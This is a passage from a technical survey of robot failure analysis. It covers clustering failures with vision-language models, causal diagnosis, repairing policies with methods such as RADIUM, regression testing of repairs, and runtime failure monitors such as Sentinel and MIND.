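The experts had sorted the kitchen failures into eight modes, so Gupta and colleagues could compare their groups with a known answer. They used a language model to rate how similar each group was to each expert mode, from 0 to 1. Coverage is the average, over the expert modes, of the rating of the closest group, and precision is the same calculation starting from the groups:

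| Method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Topic model with keywords | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Topic model with descriptions by a language model | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gupta and colleagues, one request | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Gupta and colleagues, merged requests | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The topic model sorted the failures largely by what the robot was handling. Its largest group had keywords such as "water", "mug", "pot" and "sink", another had "egg", "bowl" and "pan", and a third had "bread" and "toaster". One group could therefore contain both a step missing from the plan and a step that was executed badly. Better descriptions gave the groups sensible names but didn't separate the different kinds of failure inside them.

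### Checking the labels and the number of groups

A list of failure groups can get a perfect coverage score even when many individual failures are labelled wrongly. About a quarter of the explanations for simulated failures didn't match the expert's, and neither did 43% of those for 30 videos of a real arm. If those errors are spread unevenly across groups, the list can contain all the right groups and still be wrong about which is most common. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models can give plausible but incorrect explanations. Their models date from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer errors, which is a reason to measure the error rate again with a new model.

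Comparing the wording of explanations is a poor way to measure whether they give the right cause. On the real-arm videos, the model whose explanations were closest to the experts' by a standard measure of text similarity gave the right cause only 13% of the time, as judged by a language model. Two explanations can have nearly identical wording but give different causes, such as "the robot dropped the mug because it gripped the handle" and "the robot dropped the mug because it missed the handle". A better check is for an engineer to diagnose a random sample from each group without seeing the labels. With 50 failures and an agreement rate of 80%, that rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

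The number of groups is partly a matter of choice. In this method, the language model chooses it while trying to keep the groups coherent, distinct and complete. Gupta and colleagues accept that there is no single correct list, but the choice still affects decisions. Suppose a robot drops something 30 times and hits a door frame 20 times, so dropping is its most common failure. Splitting the same drops into ten off-centre grips, ten slippery objects and ten early releases would make hitting the door frame the most common failure instead.

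Two tests can make the choice of groups less arbitrary. The tester can repeat the grouping with different wording, or with a tenth of the failures left out, and see which failures stay together. Engineers can also ask whether one repair would plausibly fix everything in a group. If a softer gripper pad would fix the failures with slippery objects but not the early releases, the two kinds of failure belong in separate groups, at least for the people doing the repairs.

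### What the groups are good for

Gupta and colleagues also tried their method on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, and on collisions of a simulated robot navigating an office. The groups from the dashcam videos describe human driving, since people were driving the cars, and they closely resembled the crash types that the US Department of Transportation had already defined. The groups from the office robot included collisions involving thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged gaps.

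To test whether the groups were useful for repair, the researchers collected 40,000 extra training samples in parts of the office with features such as blank walls and thin objects, then retrained the robot. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was spread evenly around the office. Targeting the data clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that the named groups were necessary. Collecting extra data wherever the robot had collided, without explaining the collisions, might have worked nearly as well.

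They also gave the groups to a runtime monitor, a vision-language model that watched recent camera frames and predicted failures. The table shows its F1 score, which is high only if the monitor catches most failures and raises few false alarms. It also shows how early the warnings came:

| Monitor | Driving: familiar data | Driving: new data | Driving: warning | Office: familiar data | Office: new building | Office: warning |
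|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled failures | 65.3 | 25.2 | 0.51 s | 78.8 | 22.4 | 1.01 s |
| Vision-language model without the groups | 54.1 | 69.6 | 0.47 s | 67.4 | 40.5 | 0.76 s |
| Vision-language model with the groups | 71.4 | 77.9 | 0.61 s | 77.2 | 50.0 | 1.21 s |

Knowing the groups raised the score by 8 to 17 points in every test, and the new monitor held up much better on unfamiliar data than the trained classifiers did. The gain in warning time is less impressive, because a car at 30 mph travels only about 8 m in 0.61 seconds, which is not enough distance to stop. The test videos also contained far more collisions than ordinary driving does, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false on the road.

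### Grouping by the earliest divergence

A video of a failed rollout shows most clearly what went wrong at the end, but the cause may lie much earlier. In *Zetta ζ*, Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026) group failures by when each first departed from successful runs of the same task.

They first divide the task into milestones, such as reaching the mug, gripping it, lifting it and placing it. The first milestone that a failed run never reached shows roughly where to look. The program then compares the run's states with those of successful runs at the same milestone. A state here includes quantities such as the positions of the gripper and the object. The earliest divergence is the first time step *t* at which

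distance(*s*ₜ, *s*ʳᵉᶠ) > *ε*,

where *s*ₜ is the state of the failed run, *s*ʳᵉᶠ is a state from a successful run, and *ε* is a threshold that the tester chooses. The program groups failures using this moment and its circumstances, including the missing milestone, the position of the robot relative to the object, and the tool in use.

Three invented runs show the difference from grouping by symptom:

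| Run | How it ends | Earliest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The mug falls to the floor at 9 s | The gripper closes 2 cm off-centre at 3 s |
| B | The mug falls to the floor at 9 s | The arm clips a shelf at 8 s |
| C | The mug lands beside the rack at 12 s | The gripper closes 2 cm off-centre at 3 s |

By symptom, A belongs with B. By earliest divergence, A belongs with C, and correcting the grip might fix both.

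Ding and colleagues then diagnose only the most typical run in each group, which saves a lot of work. They check possible causes in a fixed order: the success criterion, the monitoring program, the robot's estimate of object positions, its planning and control, its recovery behaviour, and finally individual settings such as a threshold. Checking the success criterion first is sensible, because doing so could have caught the quadruped "failures" described earlier, in which the robot had correctly stopped in front of a box. Their program then checks that the same explanation fits the rest of the group, and reruns the typical case with a repair in place. The study's success rates measure this whole repair process, so they don't show how much the grouping contributed.

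This method needs recordings of successful runs and a measurement of the robot's state, while Gupta and colleagues' method needs little more than video of the failures. It also depends heavily on the threshold *ε*. If *ε* is too low, a harmless difference, such as reaching for the mug from the left, counts as the divergence. If it is too high, the method detects only the fall. A tester should at least compare each state with the nearest successful one, so that the method doesn't flag a run because the robot chose one good approach over another. And if the measured state leaves out the cause of the failure, such as a wet handle, the first difference the method detects will come after that cause.

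### Testing a suspected cause

The earliest divergence shows when a run went wrong, and a language model can suggest why. To test its explanation, engineers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away.

Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that always fails partway through a dive. The failures coincide with depth, so an engineer might suspect a leak, but the sensor's settings might also switch it off after a certain time. Time and depth increase together on an ordinary dive, so reading more dive reports won't show which explanation is right. Keeping the vehicle in shallow water for the same length of time would help distinguish them. If the sensor still fails, pressure isn't necessary for the failure, and replacing the seals would waste money.

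In a simulator, engineers can replay a failure with the same random seeds and change one condition. On hardware they need several repeats, because a real failure may not recur in every run, as in the track tests by Fremont and colleagues.

Changing one condition at a time can mislead when conditions act together. Suppose a robot fails to stop for a worker at these rates:

| | Light jacket | Dark jacket |
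|---|---|---|
| No glare | 1% | 2% |
| Glare | 2% | 40% |

A robot may fail often only when a scene contains both glare and a dark jacket. An engineer who adds each one separately to a normal scene will conclude that neither matters much. If the engineer instead starts with the failing scene, removing either one nearly eliminates the failure, so each looks like the cause. The engineer has to test all four combinations to learn that the frequent failures require both. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, so testers usually vary all the conditions at random and analyse the results.

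### Learning causes from random trials

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, looked for the causes of failure when a robot stacks one 5 cm cube on another. They ran 20,000 simulated attempts, randomly varying how far off-centre the upper cube was, the height it was dropped from, and the colours of both cubes. From the results, a program learned a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The network had arrows to success from the upper cube's position and drop height, but none from the colours.

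Those arrows can be read as causal because the variables were chosen at random. If the robot had always dropped red cubes from higher up, red cubes would have fallen more often, and colour would have looked like a cause. Randomising height and colour separately breaks the link between them.

To explain a failure, the program searches for the smallest change that would probably have led to success. In one example, the cube was 1.5 cm off-centre and the robot dropped it from 5 cm, which gave a 58% chance of success. Dropping it from between 3.2 and 4.5 cm would have raised this to 91%, so the program's explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have been enough. The program reports whichever change it finds first, which depends on the order in which it tries the variables. Both explanations are true, and an engineer should choose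 the one whose variable is easier to change.

The researchers then ran 180 trials on each of two real robots. The predicted probabilities of success matched the measured ones with scores of 71% and 69%. These scores measure how close the probabilities were, not the share of attempts the model predicted correctly. The gaps were largest at greater drop heights, because real stacks started to fail at around 2 to 3.5 cm. The advice to drop the cube from 3.2 to 4.5 cm might therefore not work on a real robot, even though the model correctly identified height as a cause.

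A second experiment, with 800,000 simulated drops of a ball into a container, showed a limit of learning causes automatically. The program found four links between properties of the container, such as its type and its height, but couldn't determine which property in each pair affected the other. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro set the directions by hand. That was easy for bowls and plates, but would be much harder for the internal variables of a driving system.

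The approach can also find causes in earlier actions. When a robot builds a tower, placing the first cube slightly off-centre counts as a success, but it can make the third cube fall. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, included the history of earlier placements in the network. The robot used the network to predict failures and correct its actions beforehand, which prevented 97% of errors when stacking a single cube and around 75% when stacking three. This is good evidence that the network had identified causes, because corrections based on coincidence would have prevented few errors.

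Robots can also run some of these tests themselves. In Thierauf and Scheutz (2024), *Self-Debugging Robots*, a robot forms a hypothesis about a fault, such as a blocked sensor, and acts to investigate it before choosing a remedy.

### Writing down when the failure occurs

Once engineers have found the conditions that matter, they can combine them into a logical rule that a person can read and a program can check. One way is to start with a failing scenario and strip it down. Suppose a warehouse robot hits a worker when the sun is low, the floor is wet, the worker wears a dark jacket and carries a box, and the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s. The tester returns one condition at a time to normal and reruns the scenario. If the robot still fails, the condition stays normal. If it now passes, the tester restores the condition. Say that the wet floor and the box turn out not to matter. The tester then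 varies the two remaining numbers to find where the failure stops, and gets a rule:

the worker's jacket is dark **and** the sun is less than 15° above the horizon **and** the robot's speed is above 0.8 m/s.

The tester should try this rule on new scenarios. If the robot fails in 90 of 100 scenarios that satisfy the rule, and in 2 of 100 just outside it, the rule describes the failure mode well. Many passes inside the rule suggest that it lacks a condition, and many failures outside it suggest that its limits are too narrow or that there is another failure mode.

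A rule also lets engineers estimate how often a failure mode occurs. If, under the disturbance model, all three conditions hold in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a worker, and the robot fails in 90% of those, this mode causes about 9 failures per 100,000 encounters. Engineers can compare that figure with the estimated total failure rate to see what share of failures the mode accounts for.

Stripping down a scenario can hide a cause when either of two conditions is enough to make the robot fail. For example, if glare and a dark jacket each cause failure on their own, a tester who removes the glare first will see the robot still fail because of the jacket. The tester then leaves the glare out, and the rule includes only the jacket. Repeating the process in a different order would reveal the glare, and so would starting from several failures in the same group.

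## Repairing the system and testing the repair

The rule for the warehouse robot, which hits workers in dark jackets when the sun is low and it is moving fast, suggests several possible repairs:

| What changes | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Add a distance sensor that glare doesn't affect | Gives the robot information it lacked | Someone has to fit it to every robot |
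| Code | Limit the speed to 0.8 m/s when the sun is below 15° | Engineers can read it, and it changes little else | Engineers must know when the failure occurs |
| Training data | Add examples of workers in dark jackets in low sun | Works when nobody can write a rule for the right behaviour | Can change behaviour elsewhere |
| Permitted conditions | Keep the robot out of sunlit aisles early and late in the day | Takes effect at once | The robot does less work |

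The cause of a failure limits which repairs can work. If glare completely hides the worker in the camera image, more training images won't help. *Kintsugi* (2026), a method that repairs robots by editing explicit rules instead of network weights, ran into a similar limit on one door-opening task. 38 attempted edits left the robot succeeding in at most 2 of 20 trials, because its motor controller could not make the narrow movement that the rules required. Restricting the conditions in which a robot may operate is often a good stopgap while engineers build a lasting repair, provided that the robot or its operators can recognise in time when those conditions no longer hold.

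### Sampling failures and repairs together

Engineers who understand a failure can often design the repair by hand. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) automated the search for a repair. They separated what a designer can change, such as a policy's weights or the planned routes of a group of drones, from disturbances the designer can't control, such as wind. Their algorithm alternates between sampling disturbances that make the current design fail and sampling designs that cope with those disturbances.

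According to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, the 2021 Texas blackout, which cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, partly prompted the work. In simulated power grids, conventional searches identified one line as the most vulnerable, but the new algorithm found that losing a second line as well could black out the whole grid.

Dawson and Fan compared their method with two others. One optimised the design against random disturbances, and the other used gradients to alternate between finding the worst disturbances and improving the design. On the power grid and on a formation of drones, these two methods produced designs that handled every failure they had predicted, but 100,000 random tests of those designs revealed a long tail of further failures. The new method's predictions matched the worst results in the random tests. Dawson and Fan also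 demonstrated a repair on a real robot arm that had to push a bottle aside. The arm knocked the bottle over with the original policy but not with the repaired one.

### RADIUM

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, extended the method to robots that steer by camera. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, θ₀ for their original values and *x* for the disturbances. *J*(θ, *x*) is the cost of the resulting rollout, and a rollout fails if its cost exceeds a threshold *J*\*. The cost could be the robustness value with its sign reversed, with a threshold of zero. RADIUM samples failures with probability

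*p*(failure *x*, given θ) ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(−[*J*\* − *J*(θ, *x*)]₊).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and [*z*]₊ means *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise (the experiments used a smooth version). Each disturbance's weight is its probability in real use, reduced according to how far the rollout fell short of failing. A failure keeps its full weight, a rollout with a cost 1 below the threshold keeps 37%, and one with a cost 3 below keeps 5%.

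The 2023 formula had no threshold and multiplied *p*(*x*) by exp(*J*), so raising the cost *J* by 5 multiplied the weight by about 150. Very severe but improbable failures could outweigh ordinary ones.

RADIUM samples repaired policies with a matching formula:

*p*(repair θ, given *x*₁ … *x*ₙ) ∝ *p*(θ; θ₀) × exp(−([*J*(θ, *x*₁) − *J*\*]₊ + … + [*J*(θ, *x*ₙ) − *J*\*]₊) / *n*).

The first term, *p*(θ; θ₀), is highest at the original policy and falls as the parameters move away from it. The second reduces the weight according to how far, on average, the policy still exceeds the threshold on the *n* sampled failures. The formula therefore gives more weight to policies that avoid all the failures and stay close to the original. If the first term is a bell curve, finding the most probable policy amounts to retraining on the failures with a penalty for the squared distance from θ₀. Staying close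 is meant to preserve what already works, but a small change in a network's parameters can sometimes change its behaviour a lot.

Using several failures can change which repair looks best. Suppose two repairs are equally close to the original policy, and the table shows how far each one's cost exceeds the threshold:

| Policy | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
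| Repair A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Repair B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Given only failure 1, the formula assigns a higher probability to repair A, which fixes that failure but makes failure 3 worse. Given all three failures, repair B is e¹·⁹ (nearly seven) times as probable as repair A.

The sampled failures also go out of date. Once the policy changes, it may pass all of them and fail in new situations, so RADIUM keeps looking for new ones:

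1. Draw some policies close to the original, and some disturbances from the disturbance model.
2. Sample new policies that cope with the current disturbances.
3. Sample new disturbances that make those policies fail.
4. Return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy with the highest repair probability.

Steps 2 and 3 use Markov chain Monte Carlo. In both formulas, RADIUM multiplies the exponent by a factor that rises from near 0 to near 1 over the rounds. The early rounds therefore explore ordinary disturbances, which makes the samples less likely to all end up in one group of failures. Many of the experiments used populations of only 5 or 10 members, too few to represent many failure modes at once.

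### RADIUM's results

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM in 12 simulated environments, including drone flight, grasping and driving. They measured each repaired policy's failure rate on 1,000 new disturbances drawn from the disturbance model, not on the failures used for the repair. In the tasks without cameras, RADIUM beat earlier methods both with and without gradients. Gradients helped less consistently in the camera tasks, where they can become unreliable when one object hides another.

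The researchers also repaired a driving policy for a tenth-scale car that steers using a depth camera:

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated trials | Failures in 20 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The simulated improvement is far too large to be chance. In the real trials, the car failed five times without the repair and once with it. If the repair had done nothing and the six failures had fallen at random among the 40 trials, the repaired car would have had at most one failure about 9% of the time. The repair probably helped, but the reported fivefold improvement is very uncertain.

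The original policy also failed nearly six times as often on the real car as in simulation, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. RADIUM can only repair failures that its simulator reproduces, and Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and dropped data packets as examples of what it would miss.

In simulation, the repaired car drove less aggressively and avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre, although its task was to overtake two vehicles. That may be the right repair, but a robot can also avoid collisions by not attempting its task, so testers should report how often the repaired robot completes its task as well as how often it fails.

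### Learning from failed attempts

Vision-language-action models usually learn only from successful demonstrations, which contain no examples of what to avoid. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) gave one such model, π0.5, two action generators that share the network that processes images and instructions. One generator learned from successes and the other from the model's own failed rollouts.

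The model produces an action by refining random noise in small steps. At each step, both generators predict a direction, and the method follows the success generator while steering away from the failure generator with strength

λ = α × (1 − cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the two predictions and α is a constant. Good and bad attempts often begin with the same reaching movement, so the predictions agree and λ is close to zero. Once they diverge, for example when a grasp starts to slip, the steering gets stronger. Too much steering does harm. On a cube-stacking task, raising α from 1 to 5 lowered the success rate from 85% to 76%.

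The researchers also used a motion planner to correct 1,000 failed rollouts, and added these to 1,500 successful ones. The table gives success rates in simulation, in per cent:

| Task | Successes only | Plus corrected failures | Plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Put a can and a banana on a plate | 39.3 | 56.0 | 71.3 |
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
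| Sort unfamiliar fruit | 10.7 | 54.7 | 64.0 |

On unfamiliar objects, most of the improvement came from the corrected failures. Some of it may only reflect the larger number of good examples. Adding 1,000 ordinary successes in place of the corrected failures would test this. The effect of steering is easier to isolate, because Zheng and colleagues ran the same trained model on a real arm with and without it. Their evidence is strong for one simple task, picking up a cube. Steering raised the success rate from 50% to 92%, with ten attempts from each of five starting positions. From one position, the arm succeeded in none of its ten attempts without steering and in eight with it.

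*WorldGuide* (2026) also learns from failures but adds no computation when the robot is in use. It trains a world model on matched pairs of successes and failures, uses that model to guide the policy's training, and then discards the model.

### Choosing demonstrations by failure group

New demonstrations are expensive if a person has to give them. Q-DEG avoided the cost by fine-tuning on the robot's own rare successes, and Gupta and colleagues used their failure groups to decide where to collect more data. Khanal, Kumar and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, used failure groups to choose each demonstration individually. Each round works as follows:

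1. Run the policy from new starting positions, and mark each failed run at the point where the policy first became unreliable and stayed so.
2. Describe that moment with six numbers, which cover the object's position and angle, the gripper's distance from it, and how far through the run the moment came.
3. Group the failures by these numbers, normally into two to six groups.
4. Among the largest groups, choose the most severe, giving lower priority to groups like those already corrected.
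5. Have a language model propose a starting position for the demonstration. A program rejects the proposal if the robot can't reach the position or the policy already succeeds from it.
6. Get one demonstration from an expert, and retrain the policy.

Khanal and colleagues compared DISEIL with methods that request help whenever the policy seems uncertain and then correct the failure that triggered the request. They used five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input, and tested the policies from starting positions held out of training. After 20 demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest success rate in nine of the ten settings and tied for first in the other. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.8 percentage points. In most of the robot settings the lead was less than twice its standard error, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single result.

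Choosing demonstrations well matters most when there are few of them. Across three of the settings, the lead over the other methods was 9.1 points after 10 demonstrations but only 2.9 after 20. With more demonstrations, the other methods cover the same weaknesses by repetition.

Khanal and colleagues also tried choosing the single failure on which the policy was most unreliable, instead of choosing a group. Performance fell by 4.4 points, more than when they removed any other part of the method. The method has not been tested on a real robot, where object positions would have to be estimated from camera images; the simulator gave them exactly. Most of the experts were programs, and a person's demonstrations would be less consistent.

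*RoboCoEvo* (2026) instead gets more training data out of each failure. It makes slightly altered copies of the failing state in a simulator, runs a recovery program from each one, and trains the policy on the results together with the original demonstrations.

### Replaying the old failures

Some of Waymo's fixes in 2025 and 2026 did not stop the same failures from recurring in service, so a repair needs as much testing as the original system. The first test is to replay the failures that prompted the repair. A robot may pass this test by chance, so passing does not prove that the repair worked.

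Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how much luck can contribute to a repair's apparent success. They tested a program that briefly takes control of a robot arm when it stalls. On a hammering task, the arm succeeded with the program in 63.5% of the scenes where it had previously failed, but it also succeeded in 43.2% of them when they were rerun without the program. The program therefore accounted for only about 20 percentage points of the 63.5%. On the three other tasks, it made no detectable difference.

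The variation came entirely from random choices in the policy. When the researchers fixed the random seeds, repeated runs of 100 scenes always gave the same result. But a repaired policy may use the same random numbers differently, so even with fixed seeds, one replay without a failure is weak evidence that the repair worked. Running both versions several times on each old failure and comparing their failure rates is a better test.

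### Failures held out from the repair

A repair can also fit the known failures too closely. If engineers train a policy on 50 failures in which the robot dropped a mug, it may learn those 50 table layouts and still drop the mug when the layout changes. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) defines a good repair as one that also fixes unseen failures of the same type without breaking what already worked.

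To test for this, engineers can set aside some failures from each group, say 10 of the 50, before they start and use them only at the end. If the search produced the failures by making small changes to a few rollouts, they should set aside whole families of similar rollouts. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of rollouts in the training set.

When there are too few failures to divide, testers can create variants, but a variant may not keep the original cause. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) started from 30 simulated failures of the Autoware driving software. Language models proposed changes to the traffic, route or weather that were meant to keep the cause of each failure, and a program turned these into runnable scenarios. Of 180 variants, 94 made the car break some rule. Reviewers confirmed the original cause in only 65 of the 180, and another 34 were borderline.

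Testers should run each test variant on the unrepaired system first, and keep it only if the system fails for the same reason as before, not just in the same way. If a repaired car passes the other variants, that shows little about the original fault.

### Searching again

Held-out failures still come from the old system, so passing them doesn't rule out new failures. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a single disturbance, a robot fails whenever *x* is above 4, and a repair makes it fail whenever *x* is below −4 instead. The repaired robot passes every old failure case, including the held-out ones, but its failure probability is still 3.2 in 100,000. Importance sampling centred on 4 would find no failures and estimate the probability as zero.

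Testers therefore need to search the repaired system from scratch and rebuild the sampling distribution from any failures they find. The new search should have at least as many rollouts as the one that found the original failures. A different search method is useful too, because engineers may have unknowingly tuned the repair to the first one.

If the searches before and after the repair both use adaptive stress testing with the same disturbance model, testers can compare the most likely failure found by each. If the first involves three 2σ errors and the second involves one 4σ error, the second is about seven times less likely, as in the earlier worked example. The total failure probability may not have fallen by the same factor.

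### Regression tests

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. These tests matter especially for learned policies, where changing the weights to fix the robot's behaviour in one situation can affect its behaviour in all the others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REDIRECT*, showed how bad this can be. They trained policies on 100 good demonstrations and 30 with a brief mistake, such as gripping a cube off-centre, so that the policies picked up the mistake as a habit. Their repair finds the moment when each flawed demonstration departs from the good ones, and replaces the next actions with those from a good demonstration. They ran the original and repaired policies from the same starting positions in three simulated tasks. The table gives the results in per cent:

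| Repair training | Success rate | Old failures repaired | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | | |
| Corrected moments only | 39.0 | 33.4 | 58.6 |
| Corrected moments and good demonstrations | 86.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 90.3 | 81.2 | 5.0 |

Training only on the corrected moments fixed a third of the old failures but broke more than half of the old successes. A tester who replayed only the failures would have recorded an improvement. Adding the good demonstrations to the training removed most of the damage. The full method also controls how strongly the corrections affect each update and removes any part of them that conflicts with the good demonstrations. It used 1% as much computation as the original training. On a real arm, with one type of policy, it raised successful cup insertions from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20.

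*AeroRSI* (2026) describes the same problem in drones that follow written directions. A policy trained only on repairs, which often involve turning, starts to turn too much during the rest of the flight. To counter this, *AeroRSI* mixes in moments from successful flights and replays the previous round's repairs during training.

Some successes lost after a repair are also due to chance. On the hammering task that Sheng and colleagues used, 36.8% of successful scenes failed when rerun with nothing changed. When a policy varies this much, testers need to rerun the unrepaired system to know how many losses to expect by chance.

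When the original and repaired systems run the same scenarios, only the scenarios where their results differ help show which system is better. Suppose a repair fixes 12 of 100 scenarios and breaks 3. If the repair made no difference overall, each changed result would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, and a split at least this uneven either way would occur about 3.5% of the time. The repair has therefore probably helped overall, but engineers should investigate the three new failures, since one of them may be more dangerous than the 12 that the repair fixed.

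Running every regression test can take a long time. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) studied driver-assistance software for seven vehicles, for which 224 simulated tests took 59 hours. They also describe two harmful updates. One made Jeeps lose drive power, and the other often disabled Tesla's Autopilot.

Their method starts with the tests that the old software passed most narrowly. If the car must stay 20 m behind the vehicle in front, a test in which it came within 21 m runs before one in which it stayed 60 m back. This works best for small updates, because a large one can cause failures in tests that the old software passed easily. They also tried skipping some of the tests, which saved up to 3.3 hours on average but found only 79% of the tests that would have failed. For a safety repair, the time saved doesn't justify missing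 the other 21%. Running every test in the new order misses none of them and usually reveals a bad repair sooner.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a robot failed once in every 500 encounters before a repair. If the repair is useless, the chance of 500 clean encounters in a row is still

(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ = 37%.

A team that stops there will often approve a repair that did nothing. Such a repair has only a 5% chance of getting through 1,500 encounters without a failure, in line with the rule of three. Even that result shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 500. A repair that halved the rate would produce the same result 22% of the time.

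A useless repair is more likely to be approved when a team tries several. If a team tries five useless repairs in turn and tests each for up to 500 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. With up to 1,500 encounters each, the chance is still about 23%. The team should count its failed attempts and give the repair that finally passes a longer test on new scenarios.

Testers can save many runs by creating the conditions that caused the failure. The warehouse robot failed in 90% of the encounters that met all three conditions in its rule. If a repair did nothing, the robot would have a 1% chance of passing two independent encounters of this kind, so two clean runs are stronger evidence against a useless repair than the 1,500 ordinary encounters in the first example. Thirty clean runs would put the failure rate under these conditions below about 10%. But these runs don't test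 for failures the repair may have caused in other conditions, so the team still needs the regression tests and a new search.

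## Detecting failures and recovering during operation

Some failures remain after every repair, either because testers haven't found them yet or because engineers can't remove the cause, such as a camera that can't see glass. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the robot during operation and raises an alarm when the robot is failing or about to fail, so that the robot or a person can limit the harm. To judge a monitor, a tester needs to know the share of failures it catches, the share of good runs in which it raises an alarm, and how quickly it reacts.

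### Comparing successive plans

Many learned policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again from a new camera image. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. When the robot is working normally, these two halves should roughly agree.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this idea in one of the two parts of a monitor called Sentinel. Sentinel draws many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets. Comparing just one old plan with one new plan can mislead, because if the robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the policy may plan to go left at one moment and right at the next, although nothing is wrong. Sentinel adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm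 when the total passes a threshold. The running total also reveals slight jitter that lasts a long time.

*SAFE* (2025), a study of monitors for vision-language-action models, found that sampling ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and a related model, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower.

### Asking whether the task is progressing

A robot can also fail while its plans agree perfectly, for example by standing still or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests made up mostly of such failures, comparing plans caught only 44% of them. The other part of Sentinel sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure". The time limit helps it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. Gupta and colleagues found that a list of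 known failure groups can help too.

In Agia's tests on a box-closing task, GPT-4o needed video to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Given only a single image, it classified every run as a failure. With video, it detected 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs. It took 14 seconds to answer on average, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough for a robot that has stalled. Newer models may well be more accurate and faster.

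Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does. In the tests where comparing plans caught 44% of failures, the combination caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. Agia also tested it on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing plans | 8 of 10 | 1 in 10 good runs | 9.8 s |
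| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 in 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 | 9.6 s |

The detection times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the robot had been failing before the monitor caught it. The samples are also small. A monitor that catches ten failures out of ten may have a true catch rate as low as 74%, and one false alarm in ten good runs could mean a true false-alarm rate from under 1% to over 40%.

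### Reading the policy's activations

A monitor can avoid sampling extra plans if the policy's internal activations already show that it is failing. *SAFE* plotted the activations of π0-FAST during simulated tasks and found that failing runs moved into the same region, even on different tasks. Its failure detector is a small network trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks to turn a policy's activations into a failure score. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

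Accuracy here is the chance that a monitor scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so guessing would give 50%. The average was 78% on simulated tasks left out of the training. On a real arm, no monitor tested exceeded 64% on unfamiliar tasks, possibly because the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

Such tests can easily make a monitor look better than it is. In one of the simulators, a run ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so failed runs always lasted longest and a monitor that only counted steps would have looked perfect. To prevent this, the researchers judged every run of a task at the length of that task's shortest run.

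A single score also doesn't explain what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with a monitor called MIND. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of thousands. A program names a feature after a recorded fact, such as "the gripper is about to close", if that fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. It keeps the name only if the match also holds in new runs. MIND tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, and compares both with good runs. If "about to close" is on while "near the bowl" is off, MIND can report that the policy chose to close the gripper too early.

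In simulation with π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of good runs. A monitor that read the raw activations caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. MIND's median delay after a failure began was 10 steps, compared with 25 for the other monitor. Ten steps is half a second at the speed of the researchers' real robot. A simple timer that raised an alarm once a run had outlasted 95% of good runs took 158 steps.

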